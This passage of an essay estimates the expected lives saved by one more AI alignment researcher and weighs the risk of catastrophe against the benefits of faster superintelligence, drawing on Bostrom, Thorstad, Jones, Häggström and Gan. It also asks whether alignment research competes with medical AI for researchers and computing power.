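The real pattern is unlikely to be so smooth. Some projects may become possible only when a field has enough people to staff a whole laboratory, and the person who completes such a team adds more than the average. The model also ignores differences in ability. If a few researchers produce most of the results, the typical researcher contributes far less than the average. Someone who doesn't yet know how good she will be should still expect to contribute the average for newcomers, since she might turn out to be one of the few. After two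 or three years she will know more about her ability, and may find that this average no longer applies to her.

The estimate of half the average is a compromise between an eighth and these more hopeful possibilities, and it applies only to a researcher who makes the field larger.

### A range from 20 lives to 10,000

The following example counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today and assumes that the catastrophe would kill all of them.

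| | Hopeful about the research, and worried | Sceptical of both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share that the field removes | 10% | 1% |
| Expected lives the field saves | 41 million | 82,000 |
| Average for each of 2,000 researchers | 20,500 | 41 |
| One more researcher, at half the average | about 10,000 | about 20 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 500 because the probabilities differ by a factor of 50 and the shares by a factor of 10. Neither column is extreme. In 2023, the sceptics gave a probability of almost exactly 0.1%, and the worried group gave one four times as high as the 5% in the other column.

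An estimate that one alignment researcher saves 10,000 lives, or 20, is thus two opinions presented as a result. An honest writer gives the inputs along with the answer, so that a reader who disagrees with one can replace it. Switching from one group of forecasters to another changes the answer far more than doubling the number of researchers from 2,000 to 4,000, which halves it.

Averaging the two columns would be misleading in a different way, because nearly all of the average comes from the first column. Someone who gives each column an even chance of being right gets an expected value of about 5,000 lives, and someone who gives the first only a 10% chance still gets about 1,000. A person can therefore think the sceptics are probably right and still get a large number, so the result depends on how firmly she rejects the worriers' view.

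Three adjustments would lower the larger figure of 10,000. If a newcomer adds an eighth of the average instead of half, it becomes about 2,700. If the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, it falls by a factor of ten. The third adjustment is to count only the risk before 2050, because many of the people alive today will have died of other causes before 2100. LEAP's experts put only 2 percentage points of their 5% in that period, which reduces 10,000 to about 4,000.

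Other assumptions give a higher estimate. Some people who have thought about the question find it plausible that each further doubling of the field would cut the risk by 10%. If so, and if the risk is 5%, one more researcher would save about 30,000 lives in expectation.

These figures cover a whole career, because the field removes a tenth or a hundredth of the risk only if people keep working on the problem. Over a 20-year career, 10,000 lives is 500 a year, and 20 lives is one a year.

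### Whether such small probabilities should count

One researcher's chance of preventing the catastrophe is about 1.25 in a million in the first column and 2.5 in a billion in the second. Some philosophers and mathematicians hold that people may ignore probabilities below a certain level, since otherwise anyone could get them to do anything by promising a large enough prize. They disagree widely about the level. The Comte de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has more recently suggested about 1 in 2,000 trillion. The chances in both columns are too small to count under Buffon's threshold but large enough under Monton's.

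Buffon's limit gives bad results when many people act together. In the first column, the 2,000 researchers jointly lower the risk by half a percentage point, a 1 in 200 chance of saving everyone. If each researcher ignored their own contribution because it was so small, they would all stop work and the whole reduction would be lost. The same reasoning would stop people voting. It therefore seems better to apply any limit to the group's combined effect. The chance in the first column is then well above the limit, but in the second column the whole field has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, which someone who accepts Buffon's limit can still ignore.

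Even on the hopeful figures, an alignment researcher will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe, and if she does, she will never find out. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of having helped somebody therefore has a reason to choose other work, even if alignment research would save more lives in expectation.

### Whether the numbers are invented

Critics also say that these probabilities are guesses expressed as percentages, and plenty of evidence supports this criticism. Grace and colleagues found that rewording a question changed the answers. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

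Even the people who run surveys can misstate what their results measure. In the report that launched LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers to one question as the probability of certain scenarios, but it had asked the experts to predict how other panelists would judge those scenarios. It later corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

None of this lets anyone avoid the question. A researcher who turns alignment down because the risk is too speculative has also made a judgement about its size, only without writing it down. One way to limit the guesswork is to work backwards from a decision. Suppose her other option would save 100 lives over a career. With 2,000 researchers and a marginal effect of half the average, alignment matches it when

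*P* × *S* ≈ 0.005%,

for instance with a risk of 0.5% of which the field removes a hundredth. She no longer needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 10%, only whether the product is above or below that line. For many people this is an easier judgement, though someone who shares the sceptics' view of both factors will land below it.

The critics are right that the calculation is too imprecise to rank projects with similar estimates. If the estimates for two alignment projects are 9,000 and 11,000 lives, the difference is no reason to prefer the second.

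### David Thorstad's arithmetic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the method and argues that people who use it have got the value of reducing risk wrong. His main target is the claim that preventing extinction has an astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in every century, and each century it survives has the value *v*. The expected value of the future is then

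*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, this value rises by exactly *f* × *v*, whatever the risk *r* is. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 5% or 50%. A higher risk means there is more to remove now, but it also means humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and the two effects cancel.

This result is a problem for people who argue that reducing the danger is enormously valuable because the danger is so large. They can avoid this problem by assuming that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 5% in this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth about five centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he shows that well-known estimates shrink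 by orders of magnitude once they include continuing risk in later centuries.

Thorstad's criticism reduces some of the largest claims about alignment to a small fraction of their size, but it barely affects the estimate of 10,000 lives per researcher in the example above, which counts only people already born. If a century is worth 8.2 billion lives, a one-tenth cut in risk is worth 820 million lives by his formula. In the example, the same cut is worth 41 million, a twentieth as many.

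Another of his papers, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, does bear on that claim. In it he argues that self-improving AI systems would run into diminishing returns because good ideas become harder to find. If he is right, the runaway growth that some forecasts of disaster rely on is less likely, and *P* should be lower. People who expect catastrophe from misuse, or from systems only somewhat more capable than today's, have less reason to lower their estimate.

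### Shulman and Thornley's case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley agree that the case for preventing catastrophes shouldn't depend on believing in astronomical value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they apply the rules that governments already use for things like road safety. When the US government assesses a regulation, it values saving one expected life at roughly $10 million. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war that costs up to $400 billion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. For 340 million Americans, that would save 340,000 expected lives, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. This is more than eight times the cost, without counting foreigners or future generations.

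Their argument concerns governments, but the same dollar value per life can be applied to one researcher. In the first column of the example, her career saves 425 expected American lives, worth over $4 billion. In the second, it saves 0.85, worth $8.5 million. Over 20 years that comes to $425,000 a year, roughly what a well-paid researcher costs to employ. So even on the sceptical figures, the benefit to Americans alone nearly covers the cost of her work, and counting everyone else in the world multiplies the benefit by 24.

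The case still depends on both guesses. If the risk is 0.1% and the field removes only a thousandth of it, a whole career's benefit to Americans falls to $850,000. Even the benefit to the world would then be about $20 million if every life were valued at the American figure, and most governments use a much lower one.

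## Lives saved sooner against a chance of losing everyone

Shulman and Thornley put a price on making a catastrophe less likely, but they leave out what people might lose if AI development slows. If advanced AI could cure most diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths. One philosopher weighed the deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe in two papers written 23 years apart and reached nearly opposite conclusions, mainly because the papers count different people.

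### Why a small gain in safety can be worth a long delay

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued from the impersonal view, in five steps:

1. With very advanced technology, the part of the universe that people can reach could support an enormous number of them, living happy lives.
2. A happy life is just as valuable if the person would not otherwise have existed.
3. Each year of delay in developing that technology therefore costs all the happy lives that people would have lived in that year.
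4. The future could last so long that even a very long delay would lose only a small part of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it.
5. A slightly better chance of getting there at all is therefore worth more than getting there much sooner.

If the good future would last a billion years with a constant population, a delay of a million years would lose 0.1% of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would gain at least as much, so it would be worth waiting a million years for. Getting a cancer drug a month sooner adds very little by comparison. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should try to maximize the safety of technological development rather than its speed.

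Step 4 assumes that humanity will be fairly safe once it has survived the present danger, which Thorstad doubts. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, its expected future would be about 10,000 years, and the same cut in risk would be worth a delay of only about ten years. Step 2 is also open to dispute, because on a person-affecting view, failing to create a happy person makes nobody worse off. Delay then matters much more, since the people alive now have only a few decades left.

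### The threshold for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) adopts that view for the sake of argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. He supposes that safe superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a young adult.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If it were launched, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

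Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 if

*x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, if people can expect *L*₀ more years without superintelligence and *L*₁ with it, launching raises life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − *L*₀ ÷ *L*₁.

If successful AI gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. Smaller gains lower it quickly:

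| Years of life left after a successful launch | Gain | Launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years and 1 month | 1 month | 0.2% |
| 41 | 1 year | 2.4% |
| 43 | 3 years | 7% |
| 60 | 20 years | 33% |
| 80 | 40 years | 50% |
| 1,400 | 1,360 years | 97% |

### Near-term medicine cannot justify a high risk

Adding a year to the average life would justify a risk of only 2.4%, about half the median estimate the LEAP experts gave for a catastrophe by 2100. Even one year would be a great achievement for near-term medicine. Most people never get the disease a given drug treats, so even a very good drug may add only days or weeks to the average life. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on radical life extension.

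People who think the risk is tiny can still accept it for modest benefits. At 0.12%, the sceptics' median estimate in the 2023 debate, about 18 extra days of life per person would be enough. But their case then depends on the risk being that low, which worried people dispute, and hardly at all on how good the medicine is.

Most near-term benefits don't require launching a superintelligence. The software that reads mammograms and the tool in Kenyan clinics already exist, and neither is close to superintelligent. Researchers can help patients by improving these tools without taking the risk described in the formula.

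Bostrom also gives a version of the formula that multiplies each lifespan by its quality, so a much better life could justify the risk in place of a much longer one. If superintelligence doubled the quality of life without lengthening it, the threshold would be 50%. Such a change, like a much longer life, would go far beyond relieving a few diseases. A life 1% better would justify a risk of about 1%.

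### How long to wait for safer systems

People don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. They can wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some of them will die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. People should then stop waiting and launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

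Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and *r* is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the result is 18.6%. After accounting for the deaths during that year, another year of safety work raises the average person's life expectancy if the risk is above that level and lowers it if the risk is below.

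His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high. If the risk falls very slowly, it is often better to launch at once because waiting achieves so little, while very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. People may still launch at a large risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, they would launch after nine years, when it is 32%.

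The waits are probably too short, because the model assumes people die too early. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. With a death rate of 0.76% and safety progress of 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years, even after allowing for the death rate of people now alive to rise as they age.

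### Discounting, risk aversion and a late pause

Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3% a year, which shrinks 1,400 expected years of life to the equivalent of about 33, and the ordinary 40 to about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. In the example with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

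Risk aversion has a similar effect. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them at once on tails, though their expected lifespan would be the same. Bostrom bases his measure of risk aversion on research into how people value extra years of life. Combined with discounting, risk aversion lowers the threshold from 44% to 35%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 61%.

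But better prospects justify only so much haste. Even if life after the launch would be infinitely good, people should wait if waiting makes them more likely to reach it. With discounting and progress of 10% a year, they should always wait while the risk is above 34%.

His more detailed models don't assume that safety research progresses steadily. He expects it to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Tests improve the plan because people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails.

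All of this depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, and Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. It also requires someone who is able to pause development. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not pause for long by itself. A government ban could push the work into military or secret projects, or become permanent. He therefore says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. But the possibility that nobody can pause is also a reason to doubt the first half of his plan, since developing the system quickly is a good idea only if the pause follows.

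### Longer lives make waiting cheaper

A fall in ordinary death rates strengthens the case for caution. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, within five years and without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, because the first five years would carry the present annual risk and the other 45 a tenth of it. It would make sense for most people to wait until superintelligence was very safe. They could decide to wait before the medical progress arrived, as long as they were confident it was coming.

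Smaller gains would change the best wait given by the formula. In the example with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is eight months. If better medicine gave the average person 42 more years instead of 40, the best wait would be 13 months. With 80 more years, the wait would be six and a half years.

Researchers who use narrow AI systems to find treatments weaken the case for rushing towards superintelligence, because each disease they cure is one fewer that people need superintelligence to cure. Someone who wants people now alive to live as long as possible can therefore support both faster medical AI and slower frontier AI.

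This effect may not be large in practice. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks such systems are more likely to raise the death rate, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter wait. Even if death rates fell sharply, the pause in his detailed models lengthens only moderately at a 3% discount rate, though people who discount the future less would wait much longer.

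Readers discussing the paper with him on an online forum complained that he never estimated how likely a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he modelled many other uncertainties in detail. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it best to wait longer, but said progress had been slow so far. He added that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, and he saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

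### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for heart disease than Russian roulette, the comparison critics have made. The patient might die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but she might die first.

He is right that doing nothing is not safe. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays unharmed, but everyone now alive will die of something unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. But the comparison treats humanity as one patient with a fatal condition, when humanity can outlive everyone now alive for as long as people have children.

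**Consent.** A heart patient decides for herself after hearing the risks. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring a solid majority of the world's population, though he doubts that they would agree. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than name a figure like 20%. If advocates of speed reply that people misunderstand their own interests, they are proposing to risk everyone's life for everyone's good, which is an extreme form of paternalism.

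A majority vote would not fully solve the problem. Surgeons may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if most other patients want the operation. But a majority that voted for delay would also harm people who are dying now and would accept the risk.

The best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so she loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, while an early launch exposes her to the full risk. An 80-year-old may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date. He adds that many ethical views give extra weight to those who are worst off, which would favour an earlier launch.

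One reply is that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life, so a risk to the young matters more. Bostrom rejects this because much of what makes old age unattractive is illness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would gamble with their grandchildren's. Bostrom thinks such family feelings roughly cancel out, because young people also want their parents to live longer. But children are too young to consent and have the most years of ordinary life to lose.

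If a patient dies in surgery, her family and country continue, whereas extinction also prevents every later generation. The person-affecting view excludes that loss by design. One forum reader illustrated the problem using a footnote in which Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected share of people who die. Under that definition, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be as good as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but it is better in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants.

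Bostrom answered that his simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also argued that deliberately killing a random part of the population might be worse than allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were identical. That is a fair defence of the simple model, but the example still shows that adding up expected years leaves out things most people care about. Bostrom's later models also add up expected years, with adjustments.

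In Bostrom's calculation, everyone faces the danger and gets the treatment. Another reader questioned the assumption that everyone would get it. If only a tenth of people did, the average lifespan after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the formula would still allow a risk of up to 77%. The other nine tenths would risk their lives and gain nothing. Bostrom mentions that the people making the decision could also gain profits and fame, but he sets that question aside.

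A closer comparison than either of these is a surgeon who operates on a whole town without asking the residents and has a financial stake in the operation. The residents may still live longer on average.

### Bostrom's defence of the narrow question

Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence could extend life radically. His main complaint is that Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the importance of the far future, now analyses only the interests of people already alive and leaves the impersonal view for future work. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from a view Bostrom does not necessarily hold. Häggström fears that powerful people such as Amodei will remember only the bold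 claim.

Häggström has been consistent about this. Bostrom had earlier taken the opposite side, claiming that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a hundred million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström also worried that politicians might take that claim literally.

Bostrom told forum readers who raised similar objections that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one of several views that a person should weigh when unsure what is right. He worked out the implications of the impersonal view in earlier papers, and he sees nothing wrong with doing the same for the person-affecting view. He also argued that governments act as if they care more about present citizens than about possible people in the distant future. They spend far more on current services than on storing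 nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change, and they leave debts to later generations.

His critics answered that caring less about the future is very different from not caring whether it happens. That seems right, and it affects the result even if one counts only people now alive, because many of them want humanity to continue. One reader tested this with a fairly modest concern for the future, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people should then wait about 22 years to launch instead of nine, and accept a risk of 16% instead of 32%.

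The readers also pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death. A small group might use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that possibility would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk.

### Wealth, longer life and acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year, so a 1% risk of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI.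 If the risk were 2%, the loss would be equivalent to 12% of consumption, and they should not start.

As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking extinction for more growth. How soon depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the greater curvature that many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of 4%.

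In his second model, people accept or refuse a single risk. Success brings 10% growth a year instead of 2%, and it may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Value of extra consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (curvature 1.01) | 35% | 57% |
| Falls quickly (curvature 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
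| Falls very quickly (curvature 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth hardly changes the cautious answers. With a curvature of 3, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 1.9% to 2.6%, because there is a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. Longer life has no such limit in the model, so the prospect of a second century of life can offset some of the risk of losing the first.

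Halving the death rate is radical life extension. If AI instead raised life expectancy from 100 years to 101 and growth stayed at 2%, the acceptable risk under Jones's formula, with a curvature of 2, would be only about 0.5%. In both his model and Bostrom's, ordinary medical progress cannot justify a large chance of extinction.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar result for AI that takes over economic decisions from people. If nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop such AI at all. The result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as people get richer.

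Jones also found that caring more about the future does not always favour caution. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the distant future more weight. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, since every later generation would also live longer. This seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but that paper assumes that people who wait can have the benefits later, whereas refusing the risk in Jones's model means giving up the longer lives forever. When waiting is possible and makes the technology safer, the 90% figure is no reason to launch early. Jones says it may be best to delay until researchers can't reduce the risk any further.

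### What safety is worth to people in a hurry

People can accept a risk and still have reason to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He compares the problem with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, and in response to which the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output. At the usual official value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

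The best level of spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and researchers could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable risk. The country should then spend 15.8% of its output each year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random over wide ranges, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. These results give no weight to future generations. If people cared about even one later generation as large as their own, the best level in the main example would rise to 29.5%.

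The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the random cases, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The evidence that alignment research works is too thin to rule these cases out. But current spending is far below even 1% of GDP, which for the United States would be about $290 billion a year. Two thousand alignment researchers at $425,000 each would cost less than $1 billion.

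Reducing risk is also valuable on Bostrom's figures. Suppose the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, and everyone would live 1,400 years after a safe launch. Launching a year earlier adds about 25 years to the average person's life expectancy at the 2.5% annual death rate he assumes. At the actual rate of 0.76%, it adds less than two years, because it still gives up a year of safety work but saves fewer people who would have died waiting. Removing one percentage point of risk without changing the launch date adds 14 years.

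In the more hopeful estimate, one more alignment researcher lowers the risk by about 1.25 in a million over a career. On the same figures, a capability researcher would do as much for people now alive by bringing the launch forward by about 40 minutes at Bostrom's death rate, or about nine hours at the actual one. Someone who makes an important discovery about general systems might well manage that. An engineer who improves a tool for reading mammograms does not bring the launch forward, so we have to judge her work by the patients it helps.

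## Whether the two aims compete for people, computing power and money

An engineer who improves software for reading mammograms and a researcher who looks for signs of deception in language models can both do useful work without getting in each other's way. Their aims compete for an input only if all of the following are true:

- Both kinds of work need it, and whatever one uses is unavailable to the other.
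- It is scarce, so people who want more of it can't easily buy, build or train more.
- It would in fact move between them. If alignment used less, some of the difference would go to health or the environment, or the reverse.

People who argue about priorities tend to stop once they have shown that something is scarce. A heart surgeon's time is very scarce, but alignment research takes none of it. And when a programmer leaves a team that builds general models to work on alignment, the team loses her but no hospital does. The cost to patients and the environment of moving one unit of an input into alignment is therefore

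(share that would otherwise have gone to near-term benefits) × (what it would have achieved there).

If the share is close to zero, so is the cost, however scarce the input is.

### How many people alignment could take

Markus and colleagues classed 12% of AI papers as asking a question about society, and 2% of AI papers concern safety. Subtracting the second figure from the first suggests that about 10% concern healthcare, the environment and other social subjects, five times the share for safety. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different years and collections of papers. On these figures, nearly nine in ten AI papers have neither purpose as their main question.

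Alignment research could therefore grow a lot without taking many people from medicine. If the field doubled from 2,000 people to 4,000 by drawing evenly from 100,000 other AI researchers, every other part of AI, including medical imaging, would lose 2% of its people. Employers would replace some of them.

### What it takes to make a scientist change subject

Newcomers are unlikely to come evenly from everywhere, because established scientists are reluctant to change subject. Myers (2020) measured this reluctance in *The Elasticity of Science*, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics it wants studied, such as brain tumours in children.

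For each of these competitions, Myers looked at how much money was on offer, how close the topic was to a scientist's earlier publications, and whether the scientist applied. From scientists' choices he inferred how much expected funding would make up for a given change of subject. A change of about 30%, which is common in the data, takes roughly $4 million (*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, 2019), far more than any of the NIH's common grants.

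Getting a researcher to change topic even slightly can take much more funding. In an example from Myers's appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next work on a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, which is slightly further from her past work. She would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the second project.

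Familiarity also affects scientists' choices much more than money does, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants.

The grants did change what scientists worked on. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

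### Moving a medical-imaging specialist into alignment

On these figures, a foundation that wanted an established specialist in medical imaging to take up alignment might have to offer her group several million dollars, and could lose her again after five years. The actual cost is probably lower, because a biologist who changes subject may have to replace instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, whereas someone who trains neural networks on scans can study language models with many of the same skills and some rented chips. The NIH also uses its targeted grants partly to fill gaps in its portfolio, so some of the $4 million may be what it takes to draw researchers to unpopular topics, and alignment may be more attractive than those.

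She would still lose her clinical collaborators, her access to patient data and her reputation among radiologists. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 decided against working on alignment for reasons like these.

Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than make up for the cost of getting them to switch fields. He also notes that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change direction, since grants nearly always require them to produce results. Paying a scientist's salary for a year to learn a new field could cost much less than a research grant large enough to make the risk of switching worthwhile.

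But as long as switching is this hard, few established specialists will move between medicine and alignment, so little of their scarce time will shift from one field to the other.

### Where alignment researchers would otherwise have worked

Students and general machine-learning engineers are much easier to attract, because they have less to give up. Someone who has just finished a doctorate on training language models can apply what she knows to alignment immediately. If no alignment group hires her, she will most likely join a company or university group that improves general models, since that work needs the same skills. So an alignment group that hires her is usually drawing her away from capability research, most of which has no direct connection with patients or the climate.

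Bengio is one exception, since some of the time he now spends on alignment came from work on medicine and the climate. There seem to be no good data on which jobs alignment researchers turned down, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

An example shows how much it matters. Suppose that of every 100 people who join alignment, five would otherwise have built medical tools. Each of those five would have saved 100 lives over a career, but employers replace them well enough to make up half of the loss. The average recruit then costs patients

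5% × 50% × 100 = 2.5 lives.

Even on the sceptical estimate, one more alignment researcher saves about 20 lives, so recruiting from the general pool looks worthwhile on both sets of assumptions. If the recruit is definitely a medical specialist, the loss to patients is 50 lives, which is more than the sceptical estimate of 20 but far less than the hopeful one of 10,000. The two fields therefore compete weakly for people overall, though the competition can be serious for a few individuals.

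### How a laboratory divides its chips

Computing power is easier to reassign than people are. A laboratory can use the same chip to answer customers' questions in the morning and to test a model for deception in the afternoon. Anthropic's registration statement, quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

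Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research means alignment, testing and the study of how AI models work internally. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the laboratory's computing power doubles every six months.

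The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control. Its hazard, or chance of happening in a given month if it has not happened yet, is

(danger from using the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*).

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time *S* grows by 0.69, and knowledge that researchers gain early lowers the hazard from every later model. *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

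More computing power for safety speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning needs no dedicated chips and comes, for instance, from watching the laboratory's products in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so raising that share from 5% to 15% makes learning only 37% faster.

### When customers should give up computing power, and when capability research should

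If the extra chips for safety come from those serving customers, new models still arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service until the 18 months are over. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by about 11.5%.

If the chips come from capability research, stronger models arrive later. The delay is modest because the laboratory's computing power keeps growing. Halving the research share would postpone the end of the process by only about four months. The delay also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so a chip taken from capability research removes about 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

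But the delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better AI models and perhaps for chips. In the model, capability research no longer needs computing power once it reaches its goal, which frees its half. If customers can use all of that half at once, their share jumps to 95%, so they lose a lot with each month of delay and do better by giving up some computing power during the 18 months. If they can't use the freed chips, perhaps because the company built them into data centres designed for training, delay harms them much less, and capability research should give up chips as well.

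With Gan's baseline numbers, taking chips from customers removes more hazard per unit of service customers lose than taking them from capability research, provided customers can use more than 63.5% of the computing power after the goal is reached. Below that level, taking chips from capability research removes more.

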